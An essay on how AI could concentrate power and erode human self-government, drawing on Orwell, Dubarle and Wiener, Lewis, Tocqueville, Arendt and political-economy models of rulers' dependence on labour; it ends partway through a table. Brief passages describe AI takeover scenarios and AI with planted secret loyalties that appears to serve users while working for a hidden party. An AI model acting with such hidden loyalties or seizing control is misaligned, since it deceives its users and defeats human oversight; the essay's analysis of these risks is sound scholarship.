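# AI and the loss of human freedom: concentrated power, world government and authoritarian control

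## What the worry is and where it began

Much of the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is about extinction, the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, could kill everyone. A separate worry is that humanity might survive, perhaps in great comfort, but no longer govern itself. A dictator or a few company executives might hold power that nobody can check. A world government, a single authority that can make and enforce law over every state, might arise to keep AI safe and then prove impossible to remove. Or people might hand more and more decisions to machines, without anyone seizing power, until they could no longer take those decisions back.

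Power is already unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. The worry about AI is that power could become far more concentrated than this, and that those left without it could never reverse the change.

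The worry comes in three versions, which need not occur together. The oldest is the loss of political freedom to rulers. Governments have always relied on police, armies and informers, who had to be willing to serve. A ruler with AI systems that watch, judge and fight might not need such people, and the population might then be unable to vote the ruler out or revolt.

People could also lose their bargaining power if machines replaced their labour, even if nobody seized power. 80,000 Hours points out that governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because happier and healthier people work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, those reasons would weaken, and strikes would achieve nothing because nobody would need the strikers' labour. Researchers call the slow form of this process gradual disempowerment, in which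 humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

A loss of independent judgement and culture would be the hardest to notice. People who get their news, advice and arguments from AI systems may drift towards opinions that suit the systems' owners, or may lose the habit of making up their own minds. Elections could continue even after voters had lost the ability to use them to express their own judgement.

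An invented story from 80,000 Hours combines the three. In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex, builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government, fearing China, places all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's forecasting models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse, and the attempt fails. Citizens who ask their personal AI advisers about the merger are told that it serves the national interest, but most of those advisers are weaker versions of the merging companies' own models. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but see no need to. The story is an illustration, not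 evidence that events will go this way. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about whether seizures of power, economic forces or interference with people's understanding would matter most.

### Survival and control

Two questions separate these futures from extinction and from one another: whether humanity survives, and who is in control.

| Who is in control | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
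|---|---|---|
| Many people | Self-government continues, with its usual quarrels | Extinction through war or accident while power is still widely spread |
| A few people | Human tyranny, or rule by a kindly few whom nobody can remove | Extinction through the acts of a small group, such as a war that its leaders start |
| AI | AI takeover or complete gradual disempowerment, with people still alive | AI takeover that ends in extinction |

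AI takeover here means AI systems seizing control for goals of their own, against the wishes of all humans. Under a tyranny, by contrast, at least some humans get what they want. In practice the two could be hard to tell apart. A dictator who receives every briefing, forecast and draft order from AI systems may belong in the middle row of the table or the bottom one, and might not know which.

"Control" in the table means power, which the German sociologist Max Weber defined as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs build on Weber to set three conditions for calling a concentration of power extreme. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody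 can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The disempowerment may be political, economic or military, or it may limit what people can know and believe. The entrenchment is often called lock-in, meaning that particular rulers, values or institutions persist for a very long time and nobody living under them can change them.

80,000 Hours instead defines extreme power concentration as a situation in which a very small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. The difference matters for borderline cases. An AI-backed bloc that permanently disempowered five billion people while a free rival survived would meet Stead and Hobbs' definition but not this one. 80,000 Hours' definition does, however, include a small group of rulers who treat everyone well.

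Tyranny comes in degrees. People under an authoritarian government cannot remove it, and it limits opposition, but it leaves some parts of life alone. A military junta that bans political parties but ignores what people say at home is authoritarian. A totalitarian government also tries to control what people think and how they live. The Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, were totalitarian. AI could conceivably help either kind of regime, but making authoritarian governments harder to remove would not necessarily make them totalitarian.

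### Why solving alignment is not enough

Most technical work on AI safety aims at alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its controllers intend. Alignment becomes more necessary as systems become more powerful, and is most necessary for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost every mental task. Successful alignment would protect people against AI takeover, but it would not determine who controls the systems or whether those people have decent goals.

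*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could illegitimately seize a state by relying on AI where earlier plotters needed human supporters. One route it describes is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Another is AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve its users while working for whoever planted the loyalty. In both cases the AI reliably does what somebody intends, so alignment has succeeded from the plotter's point of view.

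Progress on alignment could even make a power grab more tempting. 80,000 Hours observes that would-be dictators may hold back for fear that a misaligned AI might act against them; an AI they could trust would remove that fear. Some technical work does help with both misalignment and power grabs. An audit for hidden goals can expose goals that arose by accident in training as well as goals that an executive put there. But auditors need access to the model and somebody has to act on what they find, and both depend on institutions.

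Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that an AI acts in the interests of all humanity. In that sense, an AI that obeys a dictator is misaligned, so solving alignment would by definition prevent AI from serving dictators. That leaves the question of who decides what humanity's interests are.

The worry also doesn't depend on superintelligence, because human bargaining power could collapse once machines do most jobs well and cheaply enough, even if the best human experts are still better at some of them.

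### Orwell and the price of weapons

The fear of a stable tyranny backed by machines is about as old as the electronic computer, though its best-known early statement was about nuclear weapons. In October 1945, two months after the destruction of Hiroshima, the British left-wing weekly *Tribune* published George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. Orwell thought the most important thing about the new bomb was how hard it was to make.

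Orwell proposed that, with exceptions, an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Muskets, which workshops almost anywhere could make, made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Tanks, battleships and bombers reversed the trend. By Orwell's count, five states could fight a large-scale war in 1939 and only three in 1945.

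The bomb, which perhaps three or four countries had the industry to build, would push further in the same direction. Orwell thought the great powers were more likely to agree tacitly never to use it on one another than to fight the bigger wars most people expected. Under such an agreement, they would keep it as a threat against people who could not retaliate. The American writer James Burnham had already predicted a world of three great empires under self-elected oligarchies. With the bomb, Orwell argued, such empires could neither conquer one another nor fall to revolt, and the world might enter "an epoch as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". In *The Future of Socialism*, published in 1947, he also gave odds against civilisation surviving the next few hundred years.

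The forecast was right about the cold war and largely wrong about revolt. Dozens of colonies won independence in the following decades, and the Soviet bloc collapsed with its nuclear arsenal intact. One plausible reason is that nuclear weapons are useless for policing a city. Rulers who had them still needed soldiers and officials to keep order, and many of those people eventually refused. Rulers could use AI to do that work instead.

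Orwell's question about how hard a weapon is to make has a mixed answer for AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. By those figures, AI is like the battleship, which only a few can build. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are closer to the rifle, although running them on a large scale takes the same scarce chips.

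### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

Three years after Orwell's essay, Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar and theologian interested in logic, applied a similar fear to computers. He was responding to *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published in October 1948. *Le Monde* printed Dubarle's response on 28 December. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the article, that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and none in France.

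Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would gather information on production, markets and opinion, predict what people would do next, and work out the state's best move. The technology of the day led him to think this was possible in principle. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot under fire would probably fly, and designers could foresee a chess-playing machine. He compared government to a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, a contest among players with strategies, but with more players and looser rules. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player at every level and the sole coordinator of all the others. Without needing violence, it could offer anyone else a choice between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

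Dubarle also saw why the machine might fail. The rules of human affairs change while people play, as pollsters found when they failed to foresee President Truman's re-election that autumn. He thought only two conditions could make the game stable enough to predict. Either skilled players would exploit the ignorance of the masses, perhaps deliberately numbing their awareness, or people would willingly leave decisions to one or a few privileged players. Present-day writing about AI describes similar forms of manipulation and willing surrender. Dubarle feared the result could be a world state that relied on deliberate injustice to produce a merely statistical happiness.

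Most readers know Dubarle's text in English, but the French is sharper in places. Dubarle wrote that the machine's task would be simpler under "un gouvernement unique de la planète", a single government of the planet. The English version has "a human government of this planet", which loses the idea of a single government. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of French critics of technology, reprinted the French text in *Règne machinal* (2021).

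That English version comes from Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950 and later revised. Wiener quoted Dubarle at length and called the review "very penetrating", but thought the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. The governing machine was far too crude to have purposes of its own, so Wiener did not fear it as an independent ruler. Leaders might also govern without the machine, using techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought something of the kind was already under way on both sides of the cold war, where planners treated world politics as a game to be won.

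This is the danger in the human-tyranny row of the table, stated some seventy years before the current debate. But part of Wiener's reassurance depended on the machines being crude, and he did not expect them to stay that way. In the same book, he warns that a machine that can learn need not decide as people would have, and that those who hand their responsibility to it will have to face the consequences. He later argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and could be dangerous for that reason.

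Triclot argues that Dubarle's image of the governing machine lost its horror and became one of the main French ideas about computers, that they were for managing organisations rationally. *Le Monde* returned to the subject in October 1980, when the civil-service graduate Lucien Kalfon reported that the average French person appeared in two hundred automated files. Kalfon wrote that slow paperwork had often let people escape the rules, and that computers were making this harder.

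### Who holds the worry today

The people who now share this fear want incompatible things done about it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers authoritarian governments a greater risk than AI companies, which he calls "the next tier of risk" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause in AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and asks for laws that would slow the leading companies. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

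Pope Leo XIV wants stricter state and international regulation of AI, along with broad public participation, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). Peter Thiel, an investor, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, think fear of AI could be used to justify controls that lead to tyranny. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought propose spreading power out by auditing for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the best systems, and having governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier.

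Each remedy shifts power from some people to others. Wider access to the best AI makes a monopoly less likely, but it also gives more people dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. 80,000 Hours concedes that government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

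## What it would mean for people to lose their humanity

People who fear this kind of future often say that those living in it would lose their humanity. Taken literally, the phrase is odd, because someone who lives under a dictator or lets a machine plan their week is still a human being.

The idea of losing one's humanity is more exact if it distinguishes capacities from standing. The capacities are weighing reasons, forming desires that nobody instilled, and acting in ways that nobody planned. Standing means that other people have to take some account of what you decide. A political prisoner has lost nearly all standing but may have kept every capacity. A citizen raised to want only what the state supplies may still have a vote, but she has lost much of the capacity she would need to use it.

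### From power over nature to power over people

One of the most careful arguments that technology could lead people to lose their humanity predates modern computers. C. S. Lewis made it in *The Abolition of Man* (1944), a book of three lectures he gave for the University of Durham in 1943. Lewis was a literary scholar and a Christian, but the argument does not rely on Christian doctrine.

Lewis began with the phrase "man's conquest of nature" and asked who actually holds the power. A passenger who pays for a flight does not gain the power to fly, just as someone who pays a porter to carry him does not become strong. The people who make, sell or license aeroplanes, wirelesses and contraceptives can withhold them from others. Ordinary people can also be targets, since aeroplanes drop bombs and the wireless carries propaganda. Lewis concluded that what we call humanity's power over nature is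 a power that some people hold over others, with nature as the tool. His argument did not depend on anyone misusing that power, and he thought public ownership would only move it to governments and majorities.

Lewis argued that each generation shapes its successors and limits its ancestors' power by rebelling against what it inherited. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, through selective breeding and a perfected psychology, everyone born afterwards would be weaker. However wonderful their machines, their makers would have already decided how they would use them. Even within that generation, a small minority would be in charge, so the result would be the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men". Lewis called these rulers the Conditioners.

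Teachers have always tried to mould children, mostly without success. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no inclination to poetry, and Lewis credited the stubbornness of real mothers, nurses and children with defeating such schemes. The Conditioners, unlike Locke, would have methods that worked. Lewis also thought earlier teachers had been restrained by what he called the *Tao*, a Chinese word he used for the belief, which he found in Platonic, Christian, Hindu and Confucian thought, that some things really deserve love or contempt, whatever anyone feels. Teachers who hold that belief pass on standards that they must obey themselves. The Conditioners would not be restrained in this way, because they would see conscience as a product they manufacture.

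In Lewis's account, duty could not guide the Conditioners, because they have to decide whether people should go on feeling it. Concern for the survival of the species could not guide them either, since they know how to produce and remove that feeling. They would be left with "I want", which nobody can debunk because wanting something involves no claim that the want is justified. They would follow whichever impulse was strongest, and their impulses would come from "heredity, digestion, the weather, and the association of ideas". Nature would end up controlling the whole species through the moods of its rulers. Lewis thought the people they ruled might be quite happy, but he called these people artefacts rather than men.

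The first step of Lewis's argument is the strongest, because it needs no theory of value and fits AI well. A company can alter or withdraw the chatbot that its subscribers rely on. But Lewis overstated this step when he said that power over nature must always work this way. Nobody can easily take back literacy once most people can read, or an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies. The step about generations requires someone to shape minds more reliably than any regime has so far.

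The last step is the weakest, because a ruler might sincerely believe in a religion, a nation or the general happiness and never reject objective values. Lewis would reply that such a ruler is not yet a true Conditioner. That is consistent, but it means this part of his argument does not cover many plausible tyrants. It is also not obvious that people who reject objective values must simply follow their strongest feelings. They can care about what sort of people they are and discipline their other desires accordingly, although Lewis would count that care as another impulse. He conceded that kind impulses might prevail by luck. These objections do not refute the more modest conclusion that the subjects' happiness would depend on their rulers' characters and that the subjects could do nothing to improve their chances.

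### Contented subjects and unnecessary ones

In the second part of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a loss of humanity that required no science of conditioning. He doubted that democratic nations would produce many cruel tyrants. He feared a guardian state that would provide people's pleasures, direct their work, divide their inheritances and keep them in permanent childhood. Such a government, he wrote, "would degrade men without tormenting them". He thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit it, but he could not think of a better one.

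The damage comes from lack of practice. Small, detailed rules affect everyone every day, and people give way on minor matters until it becomes a habit. Elections every few years do not repair this, because people who no longer manage their own affairs will be bad at choosing someone to do it for them. Tocqueville thought elected guardians far better than unaccountable ones, but he cared less about whom he had to obey than about being forced to obey at all. He expected that a nation combining free elections with close supervision would soon either create freer institutions or submit to a single master.

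Tocqueville argued that no ancient ruler tried to supervise every subject because rulers lacked the information and the administrative machinery, and because differences of rank and custom stood in the way. Roman emperors could kill whom they liked, but they left most of daily life alone. AI could supply the information and much of the machinery. As safeguards, Tocqueville proposed local elected bodies, private associations, a free press, independent courts, and the tedious formalities that slow the powerful down.

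Modern welfare states are a partial test of his prediction. They regulate far more of life than the governments he knew, yet their citizens still sue the government, protest against it and vote it out. Extensive administration evidently does not have to produce the passivity he feared, at least over several generations.

Most people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* have no habit of freedom to lose, because they never acquired one. Huxley wrote the novel in 1931, and in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958) he listed "the abolition of free will by methodical conditioning" among its themes. The world state grows people in bottles, fits each caste to its work and hands out a calming drug, soma, at the end of the shift. The Savage, a visitor who grew up outside the system, throws a batch of soma out of a hospital window and tells the workers that they are free. They attack him. The police spray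 the crowd with soma vapour and play a recorded speech, and two minutes later the workers are in tears and kissing one another.

Mustapha Mond, one of the world's controllers in Huxley's *Brave New World*, makes a good case for the other side. He points out that people get what they want and never want what they cannot get. He admits that this involves a loss. He has read Shakespeare and thinks *Othello* is much better than the state's own entertainments, but he keeps it from the public because people cannot have tragedy without an unstable society. The Savage can only answer that he claims the right to be unhappy. Almost nobody else in the novel would want that right, so it is hard to say on whose behalf he is objecting.

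In *The Concentration Camps* (1948), the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, wrote about real totalitarian regimes. She argued that such a government needs to dominate every person in every part of life, and that spontaneity, people's capacity to do what nobody could have calculated, is "the greatest of all obstacles" to this. Supporters who had made up their own minds were therefore as dangerous to the regime as opponents. The Soviet state, for example, treated foreign communists who took refuge in Moscow as a menace. Such a regime tries to reduce people to conditioned reflexes, and its goal is "a system in which men are superfluous", which Arendt thought only the camps had achieved.

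Arendt's word "superfluous" covers two conditions that AI could separate. A regime might try to crush people's spontaneity, as the camps did, or it might need nobody and leave people free to write poems and argue about politics with no effect on anything. In the second case, people would lose their standing even though they kept their capacities. The regimes of the 1940s could not be this indifferent because they still needed the service of too many people.

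### The tower and the wall

Pope Leo XIV has made the same worry a matter of Catholic teaching. His encyclical, a letter to the whole Church, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Vatican's notice *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to factory labour and industrial capitalism.

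*Magnifica humanitas* contrasts two joint building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people who shared one language all served a single scheme to build a tower reaching to heaven, and God scattered them. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah organised the rebuilding of the city's broken wall, and priests, goldsmiths, perfumers and ordinary households each took charge of repairing the stretch in front of them.

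The Pope also holds that technology is never neutral. This goes further than Lewis's point that somebody can always withhold a technology, because it applies to design as well as ownership. Engineers who build a chatbot to answer every question immediately, and never to suggest that users work something out for themselves, have made a choice about those users, regardless of whether a company, a state or a charity runs the system.

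Lewis was thinking mostly of scientific planners and governments, while Leo pays much attention to private companies whose power can exceed that of governments. He warns of dependence and social control, and appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. Tocqueville had a similar hope for townships and associations.

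Catholic teaching differs from Tocqueville and Lewis on one point. Tocqueville wrote of people sinking below the level of humanity, and Lewis of people who had ceased to be men. The Church holds that human dignity comes from God and that nobody can lose it, whatever others do to them. Nonbelievers also have reason to prefer this way of talking, because a ruler who thought his subjects had stopped being fully human would have an excuse to treat them as livestock. It is safer to say that someone has wronged them by damaging or disregarding their capacities.

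In the story of the wall, however, Nehemiah was the servant of a Persian king, who gave him permission to rebuild it, letters of safe passage and timber. Nobody in Jerusalem had chosen that king or could remove him. People can share fully in a piece of work and still depend on the goodwill of someone they do not control.

### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

Suppose a woman controls the world's only superintelligence, which reliably does what she asks. She uses it well, so serious disease is rare and everyone has a home, an income and as much education as they like. People marry, worship, publish and argue as they choose. But no election can remove her, and no court, army or company could stop her if she changed her mind. Have her subjects lost anything?

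On a welfare view, what matters is how well people's lives go. If welfare is pleasure, they have probably gained a great deal. If it is getting what you want, they have gained nearly as much, except for those who want to govern themselves. Some philosophers think that knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want them, and self-government could be another such good. We would then have to weigh its loss against the benefits of curing malaria and cancer.

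In a variation on this case, the ruler's AI teaches every child so skilfully that none grows up wanting a say in government. Satisfaction rises, so by that measure things have improved. Most people feel that something has gone wrong, and the usual name for it is adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted, usually without noticing, to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this adjustment from deliberately training one's own desires, as when someone learns to enjoy living on less.

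The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey in Bengal in which widowers were far more likely than widows to report poor health, although there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. If low expectations can keep people from noticing that they are ill, they can also keep people from noticing that they have lost freedom.

The idea needs careful handling because almost everyone's wants adapt to their circumstances. Anyone who dismisses another person's contentment as false claims to know better than that person, as Mond does. A fairer test is whether people would keep their preference if they learned about the alternatives and had a real chance to choose them. A ruler confident of her subjects' consent could let them learn about the alternatives and choose.

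On an autonomy view, a good life is one that people direct for themselves. This requires the ability to reflect, a decent range of options and freedom from manipulation. The first version of the ruler does well by this standard in her subjects' private lives but badly in public life, where they decide nothing. The version who shapes children's wants fails almost completely, even if the children grow up happier.

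Both look worst when freedom is understood as non-domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived this old Roman idea of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997), starts from the thought that a slave with a kindly master is still a slave. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. Pettit's favourite example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything she likes, but he could withdraw his permission at any time. The ruler's subjects are all in Nora's position from the first day. Some of them will probably begin to flatter the ruler and watch their words, even if she has never punished anyone.

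| | Kind ruler who leaves wants alone | Kind ruler who shapes wants from childhood | Removable government that provides the same comforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Good | As good or better, if satisfaction is the measure | Good |
| Autonomy | Good in private life, poor in public life | Bad | Good, if people can still judge for themselves |
| Non-domination | Bad | Bad | Good, as long as the checks work |

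Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that the likelihood of interference is what reduces freedom. On their account, a ruler who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. This is persuasive for a single year, but small chances add up over a long period. If the chance that the ruler or a successor turns cruel is 1% a year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through a century safely is about 37%. The ruler could try to lower the risk by instructing her AI to preserve her present values after her death, but her subjects' descendants would then live under a plan that no living person could amend. That is very close to the power of dead planners that Lewis described.

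People under the first version of the ruler would have lost standing but kept their capacities, so none of this shows that they would have lost their humanity in the full sense. Whether those capacities would survive generations of disuse is an empirical question, and researchers have only begun to measure how relying on AI affects people's judgement. People can also value non-domination without putting it above everything else, and a family trapped in a civil war might reasonably choose the kind ruler.

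### Is there a fixed humanity to lose?

The novelist Ayn Rand wrote angry notes in the margins of her copy of *The Abolition of Man* (reproduced on the website Lewisiana). She objected that the book equated being human with tradition, and read it as saying that people who choose their own values and give up blind faith become artefacts. Her criticism is partly misplaced, since the Conditioners choose values for other people. But it applies to Lewis's insistence that his *Tao* is the only alternative to raw impulse.

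A broader form of her objection is that human beings have no fixed essence, because evolution made them and culture keeps remaking them. A hunter-gatherer might barely recognise a modern office worker. It would be strange to freeze human nature as it was in 1943, or as it is now.

One can accept all of this and still object to the Conditioners because of who decides on the change, and whether the people affected could have refused it or can undo it. Languages change constantly, and few people mind. But it would be sinister for a ministry to delete words so that nobody could express certain thoughts, even if it changed far fewer words than ordinary speakers do in a decade.

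Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to live longer, think better and feel happier, can make the same distinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that *Brave New World* shows a state using technology to stunt people, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose. An adult who changes her own moods with a drug or an implant is exercising her autonomy, and Lewis has no good reason to call her a slave.

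Children are a harder case because an embryo cannot consent. Parents already shape their children through schooling, religion and the choice of a partner, but in millions of different ways and with limited success. If most parents bought the same few enhancements from the same few firms, that variety could shrink even if nobody forced them to buy anything. Transhumanists have as much reason as Lewis to worry about that.

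The most practical objection is that people have always delegated. They trust doctors, pilots and accountants, and few city-dwellers could grow their own food. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. On that view, letting AI handle tax forms and timetables frees attention for better uses. Tocqueville, by contrast, thought people learn to govern themselves by handling small matters. Both could be right about different tasks. Forgetting how to do long division doesn't make anyone a worse citizen, but people who never have to settle a dispute with a neighbour may get worse at it.

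Delegation leaves people in charge when they can compare advisers, judge the results and dismiss an adviser who fails them, and when the adviser doesn't secretly answer to someone else. A patient who doubts her surgeon, for example, can ask another surgeon. An AI adviser could meet the same conditions, and for many people it would be the first good adviser they could afford. It would stop meeting them if the second opinion came from the same company's model, or if no human was still skilled enough to notice a mistake.

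## Why rulers have needed other people, and what happens if they no longer do

Political standing has usually depended on being useful to somebody powerful. Rulers have needed people to fight, keep records, grow food and pay taxes, and those people could refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to shoot demonstrators mutinied, and the Tsar abdicated within a week. In Gdańsk in 1980, striking shipyard workers forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union.

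The fear that AI could end this dependence rests on a four-step argument:

1. Rulers need the cooperation of soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
2. People can threaten to withhold that cooperation, which gives them leverage.
3. AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, and income from AI could replace the taxes they pay.
4. Rights that people owe to their leverage would then weaken.

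Rulers need other people's cooperation, which is the easiest step in the argument to accept. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made states more responsive. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police, and it takes a risk if it harms its soldiers' families.

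However, usefulness alone does not give people leverage. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. People have more leverage when their work is hard to force. An overseer can see whether someone is picking cotton, but not whether an engineer is trying to solve a problem. People also have to act together, because it may take ten thousand dockers to close a port, and a docker who stops work alone loses the job.

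Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who wrote about coups, told 80,000 Hours that labour is an unusual bargaining chip because nobody can seize it. A government can lock up workers but cannot take their skills and use them. Anyone who wants to invade a country or run Amazon needs many willing people, which limits how outrageous the plan can be. With capable enough AI, a rich person could turn money into labour by paying to run more copies of the AI. Hadshar was talking about future systems, and said that if AI had stopped improving at the time of the interview, she would have expected some concentration of power, but within the historical range.

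The last step is the most open to dispute, because people also have rights for reasons other than leverage, including sympathy, religion, law and habit. Many countries protect small children and severely disabled people, who could never go on strike. The main disagreement is over how much of democracy would survive if people lost their leverage. Two well-known theories in political science suggest that leverage has mattered a great deal.

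### Whose support a leader has to buy

Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In an American presidential election, the selectorate is roughly the voters, and the winning coalition is the voters who deliver a majority in the electoral college. Under a military junta, the winning coalition may be a few dozen officers.

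Leaders buy support with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which go only to their coalition, and with public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit everyone. A dictator with $1 billion to spend can give a hundred generals $10 million each. The same money split among ten million voters comes to $100 each, and a good hospital system would probably win over more of them. On this theory, democratic leaders provide public goods because bribing everyone costs too much.

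Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add the possibility of revolution and write the leader's budget as:

R + N·r·φ(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is income. N people each produce φ(g), which rises with the supply of public goods, g, and pay tax on it at rate r. R is "free resources", such as oil revenue or foreign aid, which don't depend on how the population behaves. The right side is spending on public goods, at price p, and on private goods worth z for each of the W members of the coalition.

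Revenue from AI could add to R in this budget, so taxes on people's work would matter less. Automated policing and administration could also reduce W, because the ruler would need fewer officers and officials. Some public goods, including a free press and freedom of assembly, help people to organise a revolt as well as to work productively. A leader who no longer needs the extra output has a reason to remove these goods.

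Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested part of this on data from up to 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They looked at governments facing growing unrest and built an index of civil liberties, radio ownership, strikes and financial transparency. In countries with the smallest coalitions, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the index five years later. In countries with large coalitions, the extra income had no significant effect. The effects are modest and the data are observational, and they call their measure of revolutionary threat "primitive". A follow-up, *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, found that such threats made nondemocratic leaders more likely to lose office.

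The political scientist Jessica Weeks has objected that the members of a small coalition often have power of their own and may survive the leader's fall. If she is right, generals and party bosses restrain dictators more than the theory predicts, and replacing them with AI would remove that restraint.

### Why elites have given people the vote

Rich elites gave poor majorities the vote even though those majorities were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did so because they feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise of future redistribution.

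In their model, the poor can threaten the elite only at certain times, perhaps after a lost war or a bad harvest. The elite can offer them money, but everyone knows that the elite can stop paying once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because the poor majority will still set taxes after the crisis ends.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if the poor are organised well enough to threaten the elite nearly all the time, the elite may never need to give them the vote. The poor can believe the elite's promises of payment, because the threat will force the elite to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, built a welfare state early.

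Britain, one of their main cases, extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Inequality in England and Wales, measured by the Gini coefficient on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes grew from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. The timing elsewhere also fits. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands passed democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany.

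Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too, especially to votes for women. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that rulers in the model cannot buy off some of the poor and leave the rest with nothing. A government with a large income from AI might find that easy.

If automated police could defeat any uprising, the elite in this model would never have a reason to share power, which would make democracy less likely for people who now live under dictators. The implications are less clear for people who already have the vote, because the model assumes that the elite cannot take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption on the grounds that people are difficult to exclude once they have formed parties. AI might make excluding them easier, but showing how would take a separate argument about coups.

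Rulers can't rely on promises either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, explained that institutions designed to extract wealth often last because of the same lack of trust. A population might gladly pay a dictator to step down, but the dictator can't make sure the payments will continue.

### A ruler's arithmetic

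An invented example shows how a ruler's choice between granting rights and repression could depend on labour. Suppose a country's output is 100, of which labour produces 60 and land, minerals and machines produce 40. Granting people rights costs the ruler 20, in schools, pensions and policies the ruler would not have chosen, and leaves 80. Repression halves labour's output to 30, because people leave, work slowly or hide what they make, and so leaves the ruler 70. A purely selfish ruler would therefore grant the rights.

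Now suppose that AI takes over most of the work, so that labour produces only 10 of the 100 units of output. Granting rights still leaves the ruler with 80, but repression now leaves 95, which is the 90 that doesn't depend on labour plus half of labour's 10. Repression becomes the better choice for the ruler once labour produces less than 40, because the half of labour's output that it loses is then smaller than the 20 that rights cost. People could therefore lose their leverage while still producing almost 40% of output.

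| Case | Left if the ruler grants rights | Left under repression | Better for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
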